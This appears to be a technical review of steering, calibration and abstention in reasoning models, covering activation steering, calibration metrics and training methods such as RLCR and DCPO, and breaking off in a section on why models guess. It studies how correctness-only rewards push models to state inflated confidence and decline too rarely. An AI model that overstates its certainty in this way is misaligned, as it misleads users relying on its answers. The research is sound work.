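# Steering expressed uncertainty, hedging and abstention in reasoning models

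## What is expressed uncertainty, and how can it be steered?

Expressed uncertainty is whatever in a language model's output indicates how far to trust an answer: a "maybe", a percentage, a refusal to guess. Chatbots often supply too little of it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, recount a test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time. It hedged, with phrases such as "it's possible", in only 7.5% of its responses, and it never declined to answer. (The account names the product and no particular model.)

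A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, the reasoning trace, before its final answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when its final answer checks as correct, regardless of how sure it sounded. In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) sampled traces from three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: Qwen 3, Olmo 3 Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. The models proposed an answer about eight times per trace on average, but about 87% of the traces contained only one distinct answer. After at least half of the mid-trace proposals, the next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or something similar, so these traces often express doubt about an answer that never changes.

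Steering is an attempt to change such behaviour by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, while the model runs. It leaves the model's weights unchanged. To judge whether steering works, we first need to know which kind of uncertainty the experimenter means.

### Four things that look like doubt

When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, its reasoning trace might read, "Sydney? Wait, maybe it's Canberra." The "maybe" is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) lists the words that tend to accompany voiced doubt in the mathematical traces of four reasoning models (two from the Qwen3 family, two distilled from DeepSeek-R1). "Wait" came first, with a frequency of 73.0%, followed by "maybe" with 32.9%, and "hmm" and "perhaps"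 with about 8% each. Some words on the list don't necessarily mark doubt. "Check" announces a piece of work, and "wait" can introduce a better idea, so using a count of these words as a measure of doubt requires further argument.

Hedges are vague even between people. According to studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, speakers and listeners take "possible" to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also hedge to be polite to a superior, or to limit the damage if they turn out wrong.

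Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model gives for the chance that its answer is right, as in "Canberra. Confidence: 85%." In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) represent a reasoning model's response as a triple (r, a, c), where r is the trace, a the answer and c a confidence between 0 and 1. The model generates c last, as text, based on the trace and answer it has already written. Papers differ in how they obtain the figure. Cheng and colleagues measure what they call "verbalized" confidence without requiring the model to write a number. They interrupt the trace after a proposed answer, append the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is", and average the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model gives it.

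Abstention means declining to answer because the question is unanswerable, unclear or beyond the model's knowledge, as in "I don't know which city it is." Over-abstention means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly. The line between abstention and hedging isn't sharp. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) recognises partial abstention, where a model says it can't answer and then guesses anyway. *AbstentionBench* (2025) uses a second language model as judge and instructs it to count "I am not sure" and other expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. This is sensible for a benchmark of unanswerable questions, but an intervention that only adds caveats could raise the measured abstention rate.

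The last kind of uncertainty doesn't appear in the text. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It might give 0.70 to "Canberra" and 0.25 to "Sydney", but the reader sees only "Canberra". For longer answers, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates uncertainty by averaging the logarithms of the token probabilities, exponentiating the average, and subtracting the result from one. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the exponentiated average is about 0.71, so the uncertainty is about 0.29.

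Stated confidence seems to draw on more than these token probabilities, at least in Gemma 3 27B. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested this model, which is not a reasoning model, with the chain of thought suppressed. Six measures built from token probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variance in stated confidence, while the model's activations just after the answer explained 38.0%. This gives some encouragement to anyone hoping to find a confidence signal inside a model and turn it up or down.

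### Finding a direction

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, is a stack of layers. At each token position a vector of numbers, usually several thousand long, runs up through the stack. This is the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h_new = h + (what the layer computed from h)

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so a vector that an experimenter adds at layer 20 becomes part of the input to every later layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into scores for the next token.

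Steering rests on the hypothesis that properties such as confidence correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. The usual way to find one is the difference in means. One collects activations from examples with the property and from examples without it, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

An early version, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as one for love and one for hate. Averaging over many examples cancels more of the accidental differences. For their confidence direction, Cheng and colleagues took 100 proposed answers with above-median stated confidence and 100 with below-median confidence. Steering then replaces the activation h by

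h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength. A positive α pushes towards confidence and a negative one towards doubt.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands. Two confident examples have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), with mean (4, 2). Two doubtful ones have (0, 2) and (2, 4), with mean (1, 3). The direction is v = (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). A new question produces h = (2, 2). With α = 0.5, the steered activation is (2, 2) + (1.5, −0.5) = (3.5, 1.5), close to the confident mean. With α = −0.5, it is (0.5, 2.5), close to the doubtful one.

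Two things are worth noticing in this small case. The direction contains everything that separates the two groups, wanted or not. If the confident examples also happened to be the easy questions, v would carry easiness along with confidence, and no amount of averaging would take it out. (Cheng and colleagues checked one such worry, that their direction encoded particular digits, by asking for confidence on a 1–100 scale and in words.)

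Steering adds the same push αv whatever the question and whether or not the answer is right. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Steering Works* that this amounts to changing a layer's bias, the constant it adds to every input. This suggests that steering will, by default, shift expressed uncertainty on right and wrong answers alike, although later layers may still turn the same push into different changes on different questions.

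### Layer, position and strength

An experimenter has to choose the layer and tokens at which to add the vector, and how much of it to add. Any of these choices can determine whether the steering works.

The layer and token position both matter when steering, because information appears at different layers and the model stores and reads it at particular places in the text. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could shift stated confidence by steering at the line break right after the answer, best at layers 21 to 25, or at the colon right before the confidence rating, best at layers 30 to 35. Steering one token past the line break had no effect, even though a simple classifier could still read confidence from the activations there, so steering does not necessarily work everywhere that confidence can be read. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, transplanting activations between questions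 pointed to the same line break, but confidence information was also spread through the trace and disrupting that one position had little effect, so reasoning models may have no single best position for steering.

With a reasoning trace, researchers can also choose to steer either one token or every token the model writes. Steering every token is a much larger intervention, because a trace can run to 15,000 tokens and each steered token becomes context for the next.

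The effect of a given strength α depends on the length of v. If v is a raw difference in means, α = 1 moves an activation by the full gap between the two groups, which is √10, or about 3.2, in the two-dimensional example. A paper that first rescales v to length 1 will need a different α for the same effect, so α values cannot be compared across papers without knowing how each one scaled v.

Too large an α produces broken text because the activation becomes almost entirely v, with little information left about the question. With α = 50, the activation (2, 2) becomes (152, −48), and the activation (0, 5) from a different prompt becomes (150, −45). Layers rescale the vector to a standard size before using it. Scaled to length 1, the two activations were (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1) before steering, and are (0.95, −0.30) and (0.96, −0.29) after it.

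Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove more generally that as α grows, the scores for the next token converge to values that depend on v and no longer on the prompt. A few tokens then dominate whatever the user asked, and sometimes the most likely one is a full stop or a dash. Before that point, most tokens related to the target become more likely and then less likely as α increases, which leaves a usable range in the middle. Steering reduces predictive performance even in that range. Near zero, the loss grows with the square of α, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the loss. Tests on eleven models (base, instruction-tuned and multimodal) broadly confirmed these patterns.

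Xu and colleagues give a more geometric explanation. Training leaves a model's activations in a limited region of the space, and later layers have learned to decode only vectors from that region. Strong steering moves activations outside it, and the output degrades. Their illustration is a restaurant review that turns into something like "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". They measured the trade-off on Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, neither of which is a reasoning model. The two explanations seem compatible, since a vector that consists mostly of v is also unlike anything in training. Reasoning models often fail by never finishing their trace. At high strengths, Cheng and colleagues found that continuations typically hit the length limit without giving an answer.

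### Three models and 100 questions

Whether steering has improved stated confidence depends on the measure. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Zero is perfect. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, as how often a randomly chosen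 correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. Confidence that is unrelated to correctness gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

Now let three models answer the same 100 questions, and let each get 60 right.

| Model | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
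| C | 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Model A has a single bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is 0.30. Its Brier score is (60 × 0.1² + 40 × 0.9²) / 100 = 0.33. Model B's confidence of 0.60 matches its accuracy, so its ECE is zero, and its Brier score is (60 × 0.4² + 40 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.24. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 because each model gives its correct and incorrect answers the same confidence.

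Model C gets 45 of 50 questions right at 90% confidence and 15 of 50 right at 30%. Its accuracy matches its confidence in both bins, so its ECE is zero too. Its 60 right answers and 40 wrong answers form 60 × 40 = 2,400 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 pairs, and the two tie in 750. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

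Model B's Brier score of 0.24 comes from giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy. Model A's score is 0.30² = 0.09 higher than Model B's because Model A is overconfident. Model C's score is 0.09 lower than Model B's because Model C gives lower confidence to the half of its answers that is less accurate.

Subtracting 30 points from every figure turns A into B, and takes no knowledge of any individual question. The calibration error disappears, but a reader still can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A constant push towards doubt should have the same effect. This can also happen in training. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration, ECE fell but AUROC did not rise.

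*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It judges AUROC less useful for deployment because AUROC measures only the ranking, so a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its score. Users do need accurate confidence figures, but if a model ranks its answers well, wrong figures are easy to fix by rescaling them afterwards. No order-preserving rescaling will turn B into C. If steering only achieves the step from A to B, rescaling the figures outside the model would have worked as well. A paper that reports a lower ECE after steering should therefore also report AUROC, as well as accuracy in case the steering has changed the answers.

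### Words, calibration or decisions

Steering towards doubt could have three different outcomes. It could change only the wording, adding more "maybe" to the trace while leaving the final answers and stated confidence the same. It could improve calibration, either without making confidence more informative, as in the step from A to B, or by making it more informative, as in C. Or it could improve decisions, so that the model declines questions it would have got wrong and still answers the rest.

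Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention scores 0. Answering with confidence c then beats abstaining on average only if c exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 80% when λ = 4. Model A, whose confidence is 90% throughout, answers everything and scores 60 − 160 = −100. Model B declines everything and scores 0. Model C answers only its stronger half and scores 45 − 20 = 25. Plain recalibration therefore helps when errors are heavily penalized, because it prevents the losses, but only Model C scores above 0.

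All this assumes that the model acts on its stated confidence, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* that models mostly don't. Even when the prompt announced penalties of up to 100 points, models with and without reasoning answered almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the choices of the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2-Think matched the threshold rule in only 11.9% of cases when the penalty was 10 or more. Its average score, normalised for the size of the penalty, was −0.610, and rose to −0.033 when the researchers applied the rule themselves, using the model's stated confidence. Steering could therefore make stated confidence more accurate and still leave the model answering questions it should decline.

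## Does reasoning training make stated confidence worse?

Training that rewards only correctness seems to make stated confidence modestly worse. Average stated confidence, usually already above 90%, rises by a few points. Accuracy tends to rise by more than that in the domain where the model trains, so calibration error falls there, but it tends to grow on other kinds of question. Yet finished reasoning models often state their confidence more accurately than instruction-tuned models of the same size, probably because writing a long reasoning trace helps.

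### What a correctness reward leaves out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore averages a reward of 0.6 per answer whether it claims to be 20% sure or 100% sure, and nothing in training corrects an inflated figure. Nothing directly inflates it either, so this argument on its own predicts that training will fail to improve stated confidence, not that it will make it worse.

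Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the reward depend on q by subtracting a Brier penalty. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards:

R = z − (q − z)²

A right answer now earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². Weighting these by their chances gives the average reward:

E[R] = p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

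The term p² does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so the model's average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. If p = 0.6, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 60%, 0.27 for 90%, and 0.20 for 100%.

Under this reward, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its chances accurately. If an answer has probability p of being right, reporting p earns an expected reward of p², which grows with p. Giving an answer the model knows to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but earns exactly 0. The correctness term is essential because with the Brier penalty alone, an honest 60% answer would earn −0.24 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberate mistake at 0%.

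The choice of penalty matters too. The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best average score, but its penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier term, an answer that has a 60% chance of being correct and is stated with 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average, so the deliberate mistake again earns a higher reward. All of this describes the best possible policy, which training may not find.

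### The same model before and after

Three groups have measured what a correctness-only reward does to stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without instruction tuning, one on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the other on 15,000 maths problems. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on maths with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They switched off the model's mode for writing long reasoning traces. Wang, Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on maths, but tested it as a reasoning model on eight maths benchmarks and eight others.

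| Model and test questions | Accuracy before → after | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on HotpotQA: HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| The same: six other datasets | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths: maths | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| The same: five other datasets | 47.8% → 52.5% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
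| Qwen3-8B, trace mode off, trained on maths: maths | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B as a reasoning model, trained on maths: maths | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| The same: eight other datasets | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |

ECE fell every time on the kind of question the model had trained on and rose every time on other kinds. AUROC fell in six of the seven comparisons, though some of those falls were tiny.

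ECE alone doesn't show how stated confidence changed. If a model is overconfident at every level, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so adding accuracy to ECE gives a rough estimate of average stated confidence. These estimates are between about 90% and 95% before training and between about 95% and 100% after it. On HotpotQA, accuracy of 0.40 plus ECE of 0.53 gives 93% before training, and 0.63 plus 0.37 gives 100% after it. The trained model seems to have claimed certainty about nearly everything. Its Brier score was also 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, which is the score a model gets if it states 100% confidence every time.

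Damani and colleagues asked the two models for their confidence in different ways, which makes the comparison less clean than these figures suggest. They prompted the base model to state its confidence as part of its response, but for the RLVR model they added a sentence after the answer for the model to complete with a number. When they gave the RLVR model the longer prompt they had written for RLCR, which asks for an analysis of what might be wrong, its ECE on the six other datasets dropped from 0.46 to 0.39, compared with 0.40 for the base model. The different prompts could therefore account for all of the harm outside HotpotQA, although the longer prompt might have improved the base model too. The responses were also short, averaging 92 tokens on HotpotQA for the RLVR model, so it is very different from a model like DeepSeek-R1. The rise from 0.47 to 0.52 that Wang, Luo and colleagues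 found is better evidence about that kind of reasoning model.

Ma and colleagues report a more striking number. Over the course of GRPO training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They don't say which kind of confidence they plotted, but it appears to be token probability. Alongside it they plot a measure of overconfidence, which averages the gap only over bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and this rises from 0.312 to 0.362. Those two values match their token-probability results across all five maths benchmarks. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363. (They define token-based confidence as the product of all the token probabilities, but 1,000 tokens at 0.999 each would give only 0.37, so they presumably averaged over tokens.)

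The figure that rose to 0.98 therefore probably measured how predictable the model's text had become. This rise is unsurprising, since RLVR makes successful responses more likely. A model that splits its probability evenly between two correct responses earns the full reward, just as it would by always giving one of them. Ma and colleagues' claim that, without a term that rewards variety, any optimal solution puts all its probability on a single correct response is therefore too strong, and the longer proof in their appendix allows for such a split. In any case, we can't infer from a narrow distribution over text what number the model will write when asked how sure it is.

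### Reasoning models against instruction-tuned ones

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that reasoning training does not make stated confidence worse. It compares six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters, built on four underlying models, with their non-reasoning counterparts. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets: two of trivia-style facts (TriviaQA and NonambigQA) and four of harder multiple-choice questions. For each answer, the model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning model did better on all three measures, ECE, Brier score and AUROC, in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

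Higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its non-reasoning counterpart GLM-4 got 64%, yet GLM-Z1 had the lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and the higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). On TriviaQA, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had almost the same accuracy as its counterpart Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its ECE was 0.042 against 0.129. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B spread its answers more widely across the levels.

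The results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical to the last digit on every dataset, which looks like a copying error. Leaving one of them out still gives 27 wins in 30, so the overall finding holds.

It is less clear that the finding is about training. Yoon and colleagues gave three non-reasoning models three examples of a long, self-questioning trace and asked them to reason the same way. Calibration and discrimination improved in all three models without any reasoning training. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. When they removed the detours from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces and left only the steps that led to the answer, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Most of the improvement seems to come from writing a trace that considers alternatives. A correctness reward could still inflate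 confidence, and the trace could more than offset that.

In the same set of experiments, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove or rephrase the hedges in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces, keeping the rest as close to the original as possible, and then had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continue from the edited traces. ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.109 because the model became overconfident, but AUROC also rose, from 0.782 to 0.837. The model stated almost only 95% or 65%, and mostly chose correctly between them. So changing the hedges in a trace can shift the stated confidence without making it less informative.

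*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) separates two stages of reasoning training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate long traces written by a stronger reasoning model. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way. The second is reinforcement learning. At both 14 and 32 billion parameters, the paper compares an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, an R1-Distill model built on the same base, and a model that other developers made by training the R1-Distill model further with reinforcement learning (DeepCoder and Skywork-OR1, respectively). It also compares two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

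On reasoning tasks, stated confidence mostly became more reliable at each stage. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, ECE at the larger Qwen size fell from 0.752 to 0.240 to 0.183. Most of the first drop came from accuracy rising from 10% to 66%, while average confidence seems to have stayed in the high eighties. But confidence also got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.695 to 0.813 to 0.928.

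Results differed on SimpleQA, a set of short, deliberately hard factual questions. Supervised training raised ECE from 0.625 to 0.719 at the smaller size and from 0.623 to 0.702 at the larger. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 0.705 and 0.624 respectively. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a U-shape, with calibration getting worse and then recovering. DeepSeek-R1 was better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, with an ECE of 0.324 against 0.515.

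The instruction-tuned models declined many questions that the reasoning models answered, so these figures cover different sets of questions. Zeng and colleagues therefore also compared the models on questions that all of them attempted, from SimpleQA and a second factual set. At the larger size, all three models got about 17% right, and ECE was 0.591 for the instruction-tuned model, 0.640 after supervised training and 0.600 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training therefore raised ECE by only about five points at this size. At the smaller size it raised ECE by about nine points, and reinforcement learning reversed hardly any of that increase.

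### Why the results disagree

Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on factual questions, with opposite results. The most obvious difference between the studies is how hard the questions were. The two models get about 72% right on TriviaQA, about 50% on NonambigQA, around 36% on the second factual set used by Zeng and colleagues, and 5% to 7% on SimpleQA. The reasoning model has the lower ECE on TriviaQA and NonambigQA and the higher ECE on the other two. Yoon and colleagues note that the reasoning model rarely states a confidence below 55%. A model that rarely goes that low can look well calibrated on questions it usually gets right, but not on questions it nearly always gets wrong.

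The way of asking for confidence also differed. Yoon and colleagues inserted a sentence that made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B reassess its thinking before stating its confidence, because it rarely did so unprompted. Removing that sentence changed the results only slightly, so it probably isn't the main cause here. In other cases the way of asking decides the outcome. When Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence in a separate second turn, DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551, worse than DeepSeek-V3's 0.500 under the same procedure. Their claim that the large reasoning model is consistently better calibrated doesn't hold for that prompt.

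A larger part of the disagreement comes from the studies using different models as the baseline. The studies that report harm mostly compare one model before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compare a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned relative that was trained separately and was very overconfident. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than that relative and still be worse calibrated than it was before its last stage of training.

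In the favourable studies, only the comparison of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with Skywork-OR1 isolates reinforcement learning in a model that already wrote long traces, at a size where much changed. Both teams tested this pair. On SimpleQA, reinforcement learning lowered ECE from 0.702 to 0.624. Yoon and colleagues found that it raised ECE slightly on TriviaQA (from 0.042 to 0.052) and NonambigQA (from 0.195 to 0.219), while AUROC improved by about 0.01 on each. These small, mixed changes don't support a general claim that reinforcement learning restores calibration, but they suggest that it needn't do much harm to a model that already reasons at length.

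Token probabilities and stated confidence can also change differently in the same model. In Ma and colleagues' GRPO run, overconfidence rose by one measure and fell by the other. Anyone who cites the rise from 0.88 to 0.98 as evidence about the confidence reasoning models state is probably confusing the two measures.

### Does more reasoning help?

If the trace itself improves stated confidence, a longer trace might improve it further. Yoon and colleagues interrupted traces at every tenth of their length and asked for an answer and a confidence each time. In the reasoning models, calibration and discrimination mostly improved steadily as the trace progressed, while accuracy on these factual questions barely changed. In the non-reasoning models, calibration and discrimination usually showed no clear trend and sometimes declined.

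But this holds for traces that the model ended on its own. When Yoon and colleagues forced the models to continue by adding "Wait," at the end, calibration didn't reliably improve. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the amount. According to Damani and colleagues, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models can become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning.

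Zeng and colleagues studied natural variation in trace length on science questions. Accuracy and stated confidence were both lower for longer traces, and they fell roughly together up to about 10,000 tokens. Beyond that, ECE rose modestly in the smaller models because their confidence no longer fell as fast as their accuracy. Stated confidence therefore responds to difficulty, up to a point. Longer traces may not themselves cause the errors, since hard questions presumably produce both long traces and wrong answers.

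### A few favourite numbers

Models use very few different confidence values, which is an obstacle to calibration training that doesn't show up in averages. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers clustered on the same high values as right ones.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao et al., 2026) measures the clustering by counting "effective levels", defined as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each value. A model that used ten values equally often would have ten levels. One that gave 95% for 80% of questions, 90% for 15% and 99% for the other 5% would have 1.5. The paper reports fewer than ten effective levels in models trained with either ordinary GRPO or RLCR. The clustering was already present in the base model before reinforcement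 learning, which failed to remove it.

Wang, Luo and colleagues explain why. In reinforcement learning a model learns only from the responses it samples, and the push towards any particular value is proportional to how often the model already uses it:

push towards value i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

Here πᵢ is the probability of stating value i, uᵢ is the average reward for stating it, and J is the average reward over all values. Suppose the model's true chance of being right is 0.6 and it states either 0.95 or 0.6. If it states 0.6 half the time, the push towards 0.6 is about 0.031. If it states 0.6 only 1% of the time, the push is about 0.0012, or 25 times weaker, even though 0.6 is the better figure in both cases. At that 1% rate, with eight samples per question, 92% of the groups would contain no sample that states 0.6.

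This is why real RLCR training falls well short of perfect calibration, even though the best policy under RLCR can be perfectly calibrated. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's results after RLCR on an easier and a harder maths benchmark. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder benchmark, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

### Training the confidence directly

Even so, calibration-aware training corrects much of the miscalibration. It is the main alternative to steering and the standard that steering for calibration has to meet. In the HotpotQA experiment by Damani and colleagues, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary RLVR, and an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.50. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 62.1% against 63.0%. On the six other datasets, RLCR's ECE was 0.21 against 0.46, and its AUROC was 0.68 against 0.50.

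The longer prompt accounts for only a little of this gain. Asking the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model told to skip the analysis still had an ECE of 0.09. Damani and colleagues also left the RLVR model unchanged and trained a second model to judge its answers. This did nearly as well as RLCR on HotpotQA (ECE 0.07, AUROC 0.66) but generalised less well to other datasets, where AUROC was 0.58. It also requires running two large models.

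Ma and colleagues object that RLCR lowers accuracy. If confident responses are right more often than hesitant ones, making confident responses less likely also makes right answers less likely, so a training step that reduces overconfidence can conflict with one that improves accuracy. This is compatible with the RLCR theorem, which concerns where training should end up, not each step. Their method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), separates the two goals by applying the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer tokens, and a separate reward only to the tokens that state the confidence.

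The confidence reward in DCPO is the negative distance between the model's stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the share of sampled answers that were right and the outcome for this answer (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If three of eight answers were right, the target is 0.69 for each right answer and 0.19 for each wrong one. Averaging over the group makes the target less noisy. However, the paper's optimality theorem assumes a proper scoring rule, and plain distance isn't one. If the chance of being right is 0.6, the targets are 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones, and a model that can't tell whether its answer is right gets the highest expected reward by always saying 0.8.

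With the trace mode of Qwen3-8B off, DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on maths with an ECE of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. But RLCR reduces accuracy less than these figures suggest. GRPO scored 60.4% when the researchers used its token probabilities and 57.4% when they asked it to state a confidence, so asking accounts for most of the gap. The largest drop they highlight, from 40.0% to 32.8%, is on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, so it amounts to about two problems per run. Wang, Luo and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, with RLCR at 65.3% on maths and RLVR at 64.2%.

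CalibSFT, the method of Wang, Luo and colleagues, addresses the clustering before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the stated confidence in each with a target like the one in DCPO, halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome. They then fine-tune the model on an equal number of responses for each target value, so that it sees a target of 20% as often as one of 95%. The model learns stated confidence from all of these responses but reasoning only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

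Starting RLCR from this point lowered ECE on maths from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863. On the eight other benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. The same starting point improved average ECE and AUROC for all five calibration-aware methods tested, both on maths and on the other benchmarks. The fine-tuning stage alone is less convincing because, on the non-maths benchmarks, it lowered the original Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered its AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

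Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, calculates confidence from token probabilities instead of having the model write a number. It reserves two tokens in the vocabulary, one for high confidence and one for low, and compares their probabilities at a fixed place after the answer. If the high-confidence token has a probability of 0.03 and the low-confidence token 0.01, the confidence is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01) = 75%. Because the figure is calculated rather than sampled, it can take any value between 0 and 1. It also changes smoothly with the model's weights, so ordinary gradient descent can correct it directly, even if the model never samples a better number. Fan and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration than the methods that sample a written figure, in both maths and code. The result is not stated confidence in the usual sense, because software has to calculate the figure and show it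 to the user.

The comparison with steering depends most on how much of this repair carries over to new kinds of question. For Qwen3-8B on the non-maths benchmarks, Wang, Luo and colleagues cut ECE from 0.469 in the original model to 0.182 with CalibSFT and RLCR together, but AUROC rose only from 0.657 to 0.713, compared with a rise from 0.719 to 0.863 on maths. Outside the training domain, then, most of the gain in their experiment came from the model stating lower confidence, and its stated confidence became only a little better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

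## Does reasoning training make models less willing to decline?

In most comparisons, models decline fewer unanswerable questions after reasoning training. A correctness reward directly discourages declining, though it has no such direct effect on stated confidence. This drop in declining is usually easy to reverse by adding some unanswerable questions to the training data.

### Why guessing pays

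Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models guess because the usual scoring rewards guessing over declining. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than declining.

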